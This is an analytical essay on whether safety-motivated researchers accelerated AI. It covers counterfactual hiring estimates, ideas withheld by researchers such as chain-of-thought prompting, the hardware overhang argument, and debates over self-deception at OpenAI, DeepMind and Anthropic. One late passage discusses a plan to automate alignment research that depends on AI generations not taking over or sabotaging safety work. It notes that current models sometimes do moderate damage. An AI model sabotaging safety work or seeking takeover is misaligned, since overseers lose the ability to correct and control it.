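The reasoning goes wrong in a hypothetical case where OpenAI is ready to release a chatbot now, Anthropic will be ready in four months, DeepMind in eight, and a company with no safety researchers in 24 months.

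| Who holds back | Delay before the first release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic only | None |
| DeepMind only | None |
| OpenAI only | 4 months |
| All three | 24 months |

If researchers at only Anthropic or only DeepMind held back, the release would not be delayed, and if only OpenAI's did, it would be delayed only slightly. These separate effects add up to four months, but all three groups holding back together could delay the release by two years. The hire formula does not capture this joint effect either, because it treats a recruit as replaceable even if the replacement took the job for the same reason.

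DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow supports Ngo's argument. Hassabis said he had expected the method behind it to fail because it seemed too easy, but the team went ahead and it worked. Without Irving and his colleagues, DeepMind might not have had a similar system ready in 2022.

Character.AI, an outside company, was already offering a chatbot in September 2022, so 24 months is probably too long for the technology itself. A commenter on *What just happened?* lists groups that would have carried on if everyone concerned about AI had left the field, including Google Brain, Facebook's research lab, Nvidia and many university departments, but expects that progress would have been slower and less focused. That seems right, and it suggests that r was high for almost every individual but considerably lower for the group.

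### Ideas that people kept quiet

Some researchers held back, which provides a small natural experiment. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which can make it much better at multi-step problems. According to *What just happened?*, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about the technique more than a year before it became mainstream. Ngo understands that she avoided publicising it because she worried about speeding up capabilities.

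People at EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained open language models, had noticed it too. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* had pushed hard for the group not to publicise it widely. That person is now unsure whether the silence made any difference or whether they would do the same again.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the paper that made the technique famous in January 2022. The technique had stayed secret for about a year before people outside the safety community found it themselves. If Janus had publicised it as soon as she noticed it, the field might have had it up to about a year earlier. That is a large effect for one person to have by saying nothing, but AI as a whole would have moved forward by less, because this was one technique among many and the models that could use it were still few and expensive. Moving the whole of AI forward by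 the same amount would have equalled the effect of tens of thousands of ordinary hires.

Participants supplied the dates, and noticing an effect is much easier than proving it. Another commenter guessed that having an idea is a small part of producing an advance. An early blog post about chain-of-thought prompting might have attracted a few hobbyists, while Google's paper reported systematic tests.

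Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gives a later example in the same discussion. At a retreat in early 2023, the group talked about giving language models a scratchpad to write out their thoughts, and about building software around a model to help it act as an agent. These seemed like easy ways to improve capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them. But the chain-of-thought paper was already a year old, and within months hobbyists had released AutoGPT, a program that had a language model plan and carry out tasks by itself. The group's decision not to write about these ideas therefore probably did little to delay their use.

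These cases are also a biased sample. A withheld idea enters the record only after someone else publishes it, when the person who kept quiet can say they had it first. Ideas unusual enough that nobody has rediscovered them have caused longer delays, but outsiders can't count them. Kulveit complains that people get almost no credit for steps they did not take. One commenter suggested publishing a coded fingerprint of each withheld idea, to be unlocked once others had caught up. Another had considered this but decided that recording an idea well enough to prove anything was too much work.

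### Estimates of the total

The published estimates range from days to decades, partly because they answer different questions.

| What the estimate removes | What would have come later | Size of the speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days | Christiano's guess about himself |
| The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano's guess, informed by investment |
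| The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka's guess, informed by investment |
| The AI safety community's part in advancing AI | AI capabilities | At most 24 to 48 months | Guess by a commenter on *What just happened?* |
| OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years | Ellen's guess, based on Hao's reporting |
| Actions by people close to the LessWrong community | AGI | 3% chance that it exceeds ten years | Guess by a LessWrong commenter |

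All six figures in the table are guesses, although some have more reasoning behind them than others. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion was surprised by a figure of only about five years, having thought that people believed it was 10 to 40. That range is an impression of other people's opinions, so it has even less evidence behind it than the six.

The investment estimates are the easiest to check. If the hire formula applies to money as it does to labour, a one-year, 5% increase in AI investment brings AI forward by about five and a half days when e is 0.3. This fits Christiano's guess of less than a week.

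Habryka counted each dollar ChatGPT attracted as worth three to five dollars of ordinary AI investment. In the same example, this raises the gain to about two to four weeks, at most half of his full estimate. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from his other reason, the chance that ChatGPT greatly changed the race, which neither man could measure.

The commenter who gave 24 to 48 months as an upper bound reasoned that the main requirement was scaling up small neural networks, which unrelated organisations had already begun to do by 2012. That trend was real, but it does not show when one of those organisations would have risked a large share of its computing power on a language model. Ellen looks at that decision directly and concludes that OpenAI made a difference of years. His evidence is better suited to the question, but it concerns a product like ChatGPT, and a chatbot that arrives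 three years early would not necessarily bring AGI forward by three years.

In the hire model, each ordinary hire brings AI forward by 19 minutes, so even 10,000 of them would bring it forward by only about four months. If the safety community sped AI up by several years, then either a few founders and research leaders had very large effects, or their success attracted money and people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Both are plausible. Google's records could help settle the matter if they show how large a model Jeff Dean proposed and what the company's leaders said when they turned him down.

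### The overhang argument

Some people who accept that the safety community sped up AI think this may have done good. One commenter who defended OpenAI's early work said fear of a hardware overhang was a fairly common motive there. In hindsight, the commenter thought the effect was real, and guessed that using up the overhang had done more good than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed.

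Suppose researchers reach some level of capability four years later than they otherwise would have, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. The same budget then buys four times as much computing power, so they can train a much larger model almost immediately or run four times as many copies of the one they have. The next advances come faster, and society has less time to study each model before a stronger one replaces it.

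How much this matters depends on what else is growing. Suppose a dangerous model needs 64 times as much computing power as the first useful one, and nothing else limits progress. If spending is flat, only better chips can supply the increase. If chips double in power every two years, the six doublings needed take 12 years. If the first useful model is delayed by four years, chips are already four times as powerful when it arrives, so the remaining four doublings take eight years. The dangerous model arrives on the same date either way, but the delay leaves people four fewer years to study the useful one.

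Now suppose the useful model sets off a boom whenever it appears. By the figures in *AI 2027*, GPT-4 used about 67 times as much computing power as GPT-3 had less than three years earlier, so computing power grew about 4.4-fold a year. At that pace, better chips account for only a small part of the increase, and an overhang equal to four years of chip improvement amounts to only about 11 months of growth during the boom.

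| After the first useful model | Time to the dangerous model, no delay | Time after a four-year delay | How much later the dangerous model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat | 12 years | 8 years | No later |
| Spending booms | 2.8 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |

In the boom, a delay still shortens the time between the two models, as the overhang argument predicts. It removes 11 months from that period but adds more than three years before the dangerous model arrives. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more a month of safety research is worth when researchers have strong models to study.

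A commenter on *What just happened?* who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing reached a similar view because of recent events. The commenter now thinks that if the boom in language models, and then in agents, had come four years later, the extra chip progress would not have made it go much faster.

Christiano made the argument about money as well as chips, reasoning that early spending makes the later jump in scale smaller. He thought it would be significantly better if training the first AI able to transform the economy cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion. If companies could raise at most $100 billion, they could quickly scale up the cheaper system a hundredfold, but the more expensive one only tenfold.

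#### Ngo's objection

In *What just happened?*, Ngo starts from the ordinary assumption that things take time, so doing some of them earlier lets people do more later. He adds that Christiano's own account, in which AI gradually helps to improve itself, implies that early advances compound. If so, the effect of an early push should not simply fade.

Ngo is right that the lead can last, but compounding alone does not lengthen it. If the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is, a field that gets six months ahead stays six months ahead, although the gap in capability grows. If outside improvements in chips also drive progress, the lead shrinks, because a field that starts later has better hardware at each stage than the earlier one had. The overhang argument holds only if those improvements come on roughly the same schedule whatever AI researchers do.

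*What just happened?* argues against that assumption. Ngo says that people in the safety community argued for speeding up one part of AI development after another, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. They defended making algorithms faster, increasing investment, and showing the public what models could do. Some worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the assumed limit is always whatever nobody has started working on yet.

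Chips were the strongest remaining limit, and AI companies' spending has started to change the chip supply. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He notes that the investment fund Situational Awareness recently put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. According to a commenter, the fund's research director is Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper on AI risk. Others in the discussion deny that the fund belongs to the safety community. Altman used the overhang argument to justify faster algorithmic progress, and Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

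#### Slower at each level

Defenders reply in the discussion of *What just happened?* that Ngo has misread the claim. They agree that early capabilities work makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, but claim that progress will be slower at any given level of capability, because fewer or worse chips are available when AI reaches it. They care most about the months just before AI becomes able to take over, when politicians can see what is coming and researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones.

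This argument answers Ngo's point that doing things earlier lets people do more later. At least in principle, it also holds if AI soon improves itself through better software without needing new chips, as Ngo suggests it might. The AI would still have to run its experiments on existing chips, and fewer chips would mean slower experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested, not entirely seriously, destroying some chips to slow that process down.

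The reply is weaker against the argument that demonstrations increase investment, as one of its defenders concedes. Investors who see an impressive model pay for data centres and chip factories, which are then available for later models. In the four-year example, late starters get four times as much computing power for the same money. But if early starters spend more than four times as much on chips as late starters would by the time dangerous AI arrives, they have more computing power at that point, and progress is faster.

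Two commenters doubt the effect is that large. One says that chip manufacturers are already working at capacity, so more money would not produce better hardware sooner. That may hold for a year or two, but factories take only a few years to build, and a boom that started in 2022 has had time to pay for some. The other says that an arms race would have increased the chip supply whenever it began, and faster if it began later. This objection is stronger, because a later ChatGPT would also have excited investors. If it is right, the early start does more harm only if the extra years of spending add more chips than a later start would gain from better technology and a steeper boom. Nobody in the exchange estimated the two effects.

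Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* expects that if AI does not fully automate AI research until the end of 2045, progress after that point would be slower than if automation had come earlier. Under the overhang argument, progress would be faster because there would be far more computing power. These predictions don't necessarily conflict, because Forethought is forecasting what a late arrival would probably look like. AI might be late because it is hard to build, in which case the steps after automation would probably be hard too. The forecast doesn't cover a case where people deliberately delay an AI that is easy to build.

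The timing of the hardware boom may be the strongest evidence against using up the overhang of spare chips early. One commenter on *What just happened?* thinks AI is somewhat more likely than not to begin improving itself mainly through software before the overhang runs out, and at about the time when hardware spending is growing fastest. If so, the early work helped start a boom that would supply the most new chips just as AI became better at using them.

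## Participants' testimony: error, disagreement or self-deception

Safety-motivated recruits used several arguments, including the overhang argument, to defend work that sped up AI development. Why they accepted such arguments still matters, because people who fear AI continue to join the labs and give similar reasons.

Some recruits, for example in 2017, may have thought carefully and made a bet that looked good at the time but turned out badly. If so, people should learn from the result to bet differently next time.

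The recruits may instead have disagreed with their critics about risk and benefit, and may still disagree. If so, they would make the same choices again, even knowing what followed. One well-informed person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another at 50%, and nothing so far has proved either wrong.

Alternatively, money, status and colleagues may have biased the recruits' judgement, so that they found arguments for what they already wanted to do. If so, learning from the past would be hard, because the same pressures affect how people interpret it.

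### Ngo's account

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo makes the fullest case that participants deceived themselves, and he includes himself. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and worked on its AGI safety team, where he, Jan Leike and a colleague trained virtual characters to follow written instructions. He got little done, which he now blames on feeling alienated from the work. In 2020 he left to do conceptual research at Cambridge, for less money and prestige, and in 2021 he joined OpenAI.

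At OpenAI he took Sam Altman's overhang argument for faster algorithms at face value, so he was shocked when Altman's plans for chip factories completely contradicted it. He thinks he had been "flinching away" from the possibility that Altman was not sincere. He adds that people easily explain away the discrepancies because Altman's manner is so earnest.

Ngo traces the problem to how the safety community judged its work. People asked whether a project would advance alignment more than capabilities, which required imagining what would happen without it. Anyone can imagine a future in which their own project helps a little, and nobody can check whether that future is realistic. Ngo thinks people with a job or a reputation at stake therefore settled on whichever scenario suited them.

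Others seldom challenged them in public. Some were afraid to criticise powerful people, and many followed a norm of assuming that colleagues were honestly mistaken. Ngo calls the result "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted almost any argument that an action would have good consequences and almost never said that someone was misusing such an argument. He criticises Paul Christiano for not speaking out against OpenAI while working there, and says he did no better himself.

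Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal. One participant in the discussion of his essay thought the term should apply only when a group leaves things worse than if it had done nothing. Animals would be better off if some effective altruists had not left animal welfare to work on the long-term future, but that hardly means the movement harmed animals. By this definition, the safety community pessimized alignment only if, at today's level of capabilities, alignment would be further along had the community never existed. Several participants found that implausible.

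Another participant made a narrower charge that is harder to dismiss. Some people said they would advance alignment more than capabilities, but mostly advanced capabilities, and then said that having safety-minded people in power would make up for it. Even if they are right, the fact that they changed their justification is a reason to trust them less.

### How scaling came to count as alignment

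In his replies to commenters, Ngo sorts work by how many steps separate it from the alignment problem:

| Type | Aim | Ngo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve the hard parts of alignment | MIRI's research, and Christiano's theoretical work before he joined OpenAI |
| 2 | Lead to more type 1 research | Christiano's work on human feedback at OpenAI |
| 3 | Lead to more type 2 research | Dario Amodei's scaling of language models |

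Christiano had argued persuasively against MIRI's view of AI, and many of his predictions were coming true. According to Ngo, people therefore began to treat his feedback research as typical alignment work, although it was meant as a step towards something else. Amodei could then say that larger models would help that research. Few people questioned this claim in public, and Amodei's reputation for caring about alignment later helped him build Anthropic.

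Each extra step is another chance to fail. If a larger model has a 50% chance of leading to useful feedback research, and that research has a 50% chance of leading to progress on the hard problem, scaling has only a 25% chance of helping, but it increases capabilities even if both steps fail.

The feedback research was supposed to lead to scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Ngo thinks this last step mostly never happened. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do it in a more principled way, and neither got very far.

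WebGPT, a system that searched the web before answering, needed little justification to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. As Ngo remembers it, John Schulman's argument was roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls telling everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was obviously bad. If that memory is accurate, at least one colleague saw the argument's weakness before the project's outcome was known.

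### The case for an honest bet

Sam Marks, who accepts that he follows much the same policy in his own career as Christiano and Leike did, defends the decision to start with RLHF. Christiano's goal was debate between AI systems, but Marks argues that researchers need to understand the simple method before they can interpret results from the complicated one. If they had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they could not have told whether the arguing helped or whether the model had just learned from the human judgements. Testing the simple method first is ordinary scientific practice, and it would have been a good reason to study RLHF even if the result had no commercial value.

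Eliezer Yudkowsky's early praise for OpenAI's follow-up research on summaries also supports this view, because he has been among the field's most pessimistic writers and had no stake in OpenAI's success. He was pleased that the researchers realised the method would break down if pushed too hard, and then measured how far they could push it. Another commenter pointed out that he may have liked only this part and not RLHF in general.

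Ngo called the praise surprising and useful. It moved him a bit away from thinking that the work "went badly in a predictable way" and towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. But praise for the summary research does not justify Amodei's separate decision to train one model on 10,000 chips.

### Whether disagreement is enough

One commenter on *What just happened?* argues that Ngo does not need self-deception to explain what happened, because alignment is poorly understood and people who start from different assumptions will reach very different conclusions without anyone being especially biased.

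The commenter's example is disagreement about who will do the alignment research. If humans have to do nearly all of it, making AI more capable mainly shortens the time they have. If AI systems will do 90% of it, more capable AI speeds up the research as well as increasing the danger, and someone can do more good than harm even if they advance capabilities more than alignment. People also disagree about whether to concentrate on surviving or on making the future good if we survive. Someone who cares most about the quality of the future will worry less about a small increase in the risk of extinction.

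Ngo admits he can't show that a fair accounting would find more harm than good, because the accounting would depend on the same counterfactuals he thinks nobody can evaluate. He relies instead on signs of slanted reasoning. For example, the first version of Christiano's retrospective on RLHF didn't mention ChatGPT, though it was published soon after ChatGPT's release. The omission is strange, but it is weak evidence of motive, because someone who sincerely believed that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success would have had less reason to bring it up.

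### Money, status and enjoyment

Another commenter, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy group in 2018, describes pressure from colleagues. Staff there advised researchers who were asked about extinction to say that such alarm came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design", then to steer the conversation to health or climate. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who did not know the technical case for worrying, not from the top of the company. Later, supporting safety work improved a person's standing.

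Jan Kulveit explains how such pressure could shift well-meaning people's beliefs until the rewarding choice seems harmless, or even helpful. They rarely decide to help kill everyone for money, and intelligent people just produce smarter justifications.

Kulveit also thinks Ngo underestimates the disadvantages of refusing. Between 2023 and 2025 his own group, which had kept quiet about ways to improve language models, had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since. Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for his integrity because he joined OpenAI and then left it. Kulveit argues that with even better foresight, Kokotajlo would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him.

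Some people resist this pressure. One commenter says they could very likely earn ten times as much in a capabilities job but would much rather not die. People like this are easy to miss in a history of the labs because they never worked at one.

Enjoyment may have mattered as much as money, since someone who loves the work can talk themselves into it without feeling greedy. Another commenter remembers Amodei staying up late to code when he first got excited about machine learning, and saying something like "wow, I think I could actually be really good at this!" A different participant suspects that most people in AI safety are at heart more excited by AI than repelled by it.

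Ngo has incentives too. A commenter pointed out that his contrarian views have won him many admirers and that he probably has more status now than he did at OpenAI. Ngo concedes that he recommends sacrifice while having money and prestige from his time there. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he says that speaking out is harder for researchers who are younger or less wealthy. His confession about OpenAI is still the best direct evidence of self-deception, but it comes from one person who now gains from having changed sides.

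### People who left, and people who stayed

Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly with AGI. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that he said made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists reported on the practice, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, but he had already refused to sign by then.

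Leike resigned the next month. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic before the end of May. He had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders but still believed in doing alignment research at a frontier lab, so his departure fits lasting disagreement better than a change of mind about the whole approach.

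Geoffrey Irving gave a more ambivalent account when he left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work in labs makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the arguments for doing this work were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". Ngo gives Irving and Christiano only a little credit for going into government, because he sees government as another kind of power.

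A participant objected that Christiano had first left OpenAI for a small research nonprofit, a surprising move for someone attracted to money and prestige. Ngo replied that a few years at a lab provide most of the benefits, so leaving doesn't conflict much with his theory. But if he explains staying as giving in to incentives and leaving as having already collected the rewards, resignations cannot count as evidence against his theory.

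Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. Fortune (2026) reported that his post about it had more than 150 million views within two days, and counted the resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and told the reporter that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value.

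An Anthropic researcher who left the AI industry altogether thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies are under, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He said researchers could see the danger clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported his claim that many executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private. Public statements may therefore understate how worried people at the labs are.

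Coxon gave up the shares, which makes him credible about what he believed when he left. His reasons for joining are less clear, so he may not have been a safety-motivated recruit. He also gained a huge audience. A commenter in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* argued that the newspaper coverage cannot have been spontaneous, and that Coxon must have found a journalist beforehand and timed his exit to the article. Such planning is sensible for someone who wants a warning to spread, but the fame also rewarded him personally.

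Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. Axios reported that he said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Marks also stayed, and wrote in response to Coxon that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, another Fortune article (2026) reported. The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

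These people evidently do not believe that AI is safe, so if they are deceiving themselves, it is more likely about what would happen if they stopped working on it. The belief that a rival would do the same work anyway is convenient for everyone at a lab and very hard to test from inside one.

### Telling the explanations apart

| What to look for | Honest bet that failed | Lasting disagreement | Bent judgement |
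|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to ChatGPT | Admits the mistake and changes course | Gives the same reasons and says why they still hold | Finds new reasons to do the same work |
| Chance to leave for less pay or status | Sometimes takes it | Sometimes takes it | Rarely takes it |
| Conditions for changing course, stated in advance | Follows them when they are met | Can show they have not been met | Never states any, or ignores them |

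Each sign is weak evidence on its own. Suppose a researcher's old work is equally likely to be explained by an honest bet that failed, a lasting disagreement or biased judgement, and she still defends it after ChatGPT's release. If 30% of people who had made an honest bet would do so, compared with 80% of those with a lasting disagreement and 90% of those with biased judgement, the probabilities become 15%, 40% and 45% respectively. Her refusal to change her mind makes an honest bet less likely, but it barely helps to distinguish disagreement from biased judgement.

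She then takes a worse-paid job outside the labs. If 30% of people in the first two groups would do that, but only 10% of those with distorted judgement, the chance that her judgement was distorted falls to 21% and the chance of disagreement rises to 57%. In this example, giving up pay is more informative than continuing to defend her past decisions.

Christiano's case looks mostly like lasting disagreement, with some honest error. He explained his motives in papers years before ChatGPT, left OpenAI for a nonprofit, and has admitted that the research he hoped RLHF would make possible went worse than he expected. He also appears to be the Paul who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. A critic with past ties to the company replied that such ties had led safety researchers, including Paul and the critic,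 "to behave in low-integrity ways". If Ngo is right about incentives, joining the board is risky even for someone with a good record.

The evidence of distorted judgement is stronger in Amodei's case. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not want to speed up AI development, but it later did, without having said publicly what would justify the change. He gained a great deal of money and influence as a result. He may also have sincerely concluded that Anthropic could do more good at the frontier, and no public document rules that out.

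Biased judgement best explains why so few people at the labs criticised their employers before ChatGPT's release. Safety researchers disagreed about a great deal in private, so honest disagreement should have produced more public argument.

### Ngo's proposed norms

Ngo no longer wants to promote "alignment research" as a cause, because he thinks the term now covers too much harmful work. He proposes several rules for people who still want to solve the problem:

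- Distrust arguments that an action is harmful in general but helpful in one's own case. They resemble an investor's promise to make money from a bubble and sell before it bursts.
- Choose as if deciding for many people, because others will copy the decision or reason the same way.
- State in public which beliefs a decision depends on, and say so when they turn out to be false or stop mattering.
- Be willing to give up money, prestige or power. MIRI, for example, stopped publishing most of its research for fear of advancing capabilities.

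He would also presume that people who appeal to counterfactuals nobody can check are rationalising, unless they have shown they would criticise their own employer. He does not accept generosity as a substitute, because Sam Bankman-Fried gave away a fortune and turned out to be a fraud.

One participant thought this presumption would demand too much conformity and rule out many good plans, and preferred that people do their best to reason about hard counterfactuals, even if some rationalise. Another noted that the rule about choosing for many people could support joining a lab, because if everyone who feared AI followed Ngo's advice, only people who did not fear it would build it. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep up the sacrifices without better rewards. Ngo answered that he would accept a smaller community of people who could.

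Stating one's reasons in advance is the most useful of these rules because it helps whether the recruits were mistaken, disagreed with their critics or deceived themselves. It lets honest people see when they were wrong, shows critics exactly what they disagree about, and makes it harder to swap one justification for another.

The labs' current plan is to automate alignment research, which Anthropic has been pushing to do. Ngo considers this almost the same as automating capabilities research. Marks says the plan works if each generation of AI fails to take over, does not sabotage the safety work, and is good enough at that work to help make the next generation safe. Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close a system is to taking over, so a lab could believe the plan was working until it failed.

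Marks has proposed a test of his own motives: if he would be glad for every AI developer to have his research, he is probably not doing it just to help Anthropic win. He admits that he has been publishing less, partly because some of the work would make competitors' models more valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. He says this is "maybe a bad sign".

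## What the record implies about AI risk careers

Whether the earlier recruits made honest mistakes or deceived themselves, someone choosing a career now needs to know what their record predicts. The argument from that record to a warning against AI risk careers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Past recruits sped up AI.
2. The speed-up did harm.
3. The good they did was too small to outweigh the harm.
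4. Future recruits will resemble them.
5. The expected effect of an AI risk career is therefore negative, or nobody can tell its sign.

The evidence for premise 1 is good, although estimates of the speed-up range from days for one researcher to years for the whole community. The conclusion combines two judgments that call for different responses. If the expected effect is negative, people who fear AI should do something else. If it is unknown whether the effect is positive or negative, they have learned much less, because the same may be true of many ambitious careers.

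### Did faster progress do harm?

One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* argues for more time because speeding AI up removes the quieter years before an event like the Hugging Face break-in, when people could have worked on problems that were hard to explain and had no commercial value. Companies have their own reasons to fix problems that customers and politicians can see. After such an event, chief executives pay attention and researchers have real misbehaviour to study, and the participant expects this stage to last about as long whenever it begins. Much of the earlier work would have failed, but knowing the dead ends would have helped later.

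Another participant answered that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to spend money on it without being obvious enough for the world to stop until somebody solves it. If companies keep going, the last stage may be too short to solve even the obvious problems, so solutions prepared in advance become more valuable.

A sceptic of delay asked what researchers would have done with the extra years. If they had avoided every experiment that might improve AI, they would have had to solve alignment through theory alone, knowing little about how the eventual systems would learn. They would then have had to persuade labs run by strangers to use the solution. Campaigners would have approached senators as outsiders, without public warnings from chief executives about the danger. These are fair points, but researchers had other options. Christiano, for example, has said they could have spent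 the time on methods that worked with small models.

Some people think the early start made AI safer, usually because of the overhang argument. One commenter thought OpenAI's founding was probably harmful when it happened, but now suspects that AI is improving gradually partly because of the early start. The commenter expects to stay unsure about the net effect until AGI arrives.

Others want AI sooner because of its possible benefits. Another participant pointed out that many people who worry about AGI also hope it will cure cancer and end poverty, and see few other ways to get those things soon. They may consider a substantial risk worth taking. The history can't settle premise 2 for them, because most of the harm or benefit has not happened yet.

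### How today's AI could have been worse

Sam Marks of Anthropic complains that people discuss AI safety as if the situation were as bad as it could be. Besides the readable reasoning that he credits to language models, he names two things that could have turned out worse:

- Today's models could cause a great deal of damage, but they mostly refrain. Marks admits that they sometimes do a moderate amount.
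- Models can help with tasks whose results no program can check, such as investigating another model's behaviour. They might have been good only at things like increasing the money in a bank account.

Marks thinks language models probably deserve much of the credit for both. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of this to luck and does not think it shows the field's strategy was good.

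Safety-motivated recruits steered AI towards language models largely by scaling them, which also sped AI up, so it is hard to credit them for one without blaming them for the other. As with RLHF, the sooner others would have done the same, the less harm the recruits did and the less credit they deserve. One commenter on *What just happened?* calls it "accounting fraud" to treat one's good effects as counterfactual and one's bad effects as inevitable. Critics who treat only the bad effects as counterfactual make the same mistake.

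Marks also thinks that successful alignment work will almost inevitably make AI more profitable, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, a model that ignores instructions is misaligned and hard to sell. Another participant said more bluntly that a company can't release a model it can't align, and that without releases it struggles to pay for the next one. Some acceleration is therefore a normal side effect of useful alignment research, and finding it in the record does not by itself show that the research was a mistake.

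### Overall harm, or a failed strategy

A participant whom Ngo calls Tom distinguishes the charge that the safety community left the world worse off from the charge that it failed in its aim of advancing alignment more than capabilities. Critics often conflate the two. Tom thinks it is very unclear whether the first charge is true, but he finds the second quite plausible. He expects that if everyone who feared AI had refused to do capabilities work, alignment would be further along at today's level of capability. Most of Anthropic's people might have been doing alignment research, whereas he estimates that 90% work on capabilities. There might also have been many more organisations like METR.

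The two charges compare what happened with different alternatives. In this invented example, alignment needs 100 units of work, starting in 2020, before dangerous AI arrives:

| What the safety community does | Alignment work per year | Dangerous AI arrives | Work finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never exists | 2 units | 2040 | 40 units |
| It works on both alignment and capabilities | 6 units | 2030 | 60 units |
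| It refuses capabilities work | 7 units | 2038 | 126 units |

If the community works on both capabilities and alignment, alignment gets further than it would have without the community, so the community does no overall harm. Its strategy still fails, because alignment would have been finished if the community had refused capabilities work. Different inputs change both conclusions. If the community had brought dangerous AI forward to 2026, only 36 units of alignment work would be finished, and the community would have done overall harm. If researchers without access to frontier models could finish only three units a year, refusing capabilities work would yield 54 units, and working on both would have been the better choice.

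The participant who answered Tom finds it more plausible that the strategy of Anthropic's founders failed than that the whole community's did, particularly if Anthropic drew people away from safety work.

The best-documented cases, GPT-3, RLHF and Anthropic, are mainly evidence of a failed strategy rather than of overall harm. Overall harm would be a reason to stay out of the field, but a failed strategy is a reason to join it and refuse capabilities work, since the people in the table's last row also have careers in AI risk. Critics who cite these cases against every AI risk career claim more than the cases can support.

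### A break-even sum

One commenter on *What just happened?* asked for a numerical estimate of the harm from accelerating the race, instead of "vibes". The inputs here are illustrative, but they show which disagreements matter.

Suppose that each month by which AI arrives sooner adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Someone would believe this if they put the total risk at 12% and thought that an extra year of preparation would remove a twentieth of it. The reduction in risk needed to break even is then:

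reduction needed = months gained × risk added per month

A six-month speed-up adds 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 points of risk. If the same recruits' safety work lowered the risk by 0.5 points, they did more good than harm. In the table, the 0.5 stays fixed and the other inputs vary.

| Months gained | Risk added per month, in points | Total risk added | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 lower |
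| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | None |
| 24 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.7 higher |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 higher |
| 6 | −0.02 | −0.12 | 0.62 lower |

The sign flips when the speed-up passes ten months. With a six-month speed-up, it flips when each month adds more than about 0.083 points of risk. Someone would estimate roughly 0.2 points a month if they put the total risk at 50% and again thought a year of preparation would remove a twentieth of it. The last row is for people who accept the overhang argument and think an early start lowers the risk.

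The benefit is uncertain too. If the safety work has only a 50% chance of removing its 0.5 points, the expected benefit is 0.25 points, which is less than the 0.3 needed to offset six months. The chance of success would have to be at least 60%.

Estimates of how many months the whole community has brought AI forward vary far too widely for this calculation to show whether its net effect is positive or negative. The calculation is more useful for individuals. An ordinary hire at a frontier lab who brings AI forward by 19 minutes has to lower the risk by only about one in 4.6 million to make up for it, while a founder who brings it forward by six months has to lower the risk by the full 0.3 percentage points.

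People who want AI sooner would also count its benefits. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, an extra 0.05 percentage points of risk means four million expected deaths. About five million people die each month from all causes, so if earlier AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, each month gained would save half a million people. For a single month gained to offset the added risk, AI would have to prevent about four-fifths of that month's deaths. For anyone who also values future generations, extinction would be a far greater loss than eight billion deaths, and the case for speed becomes much weaker.

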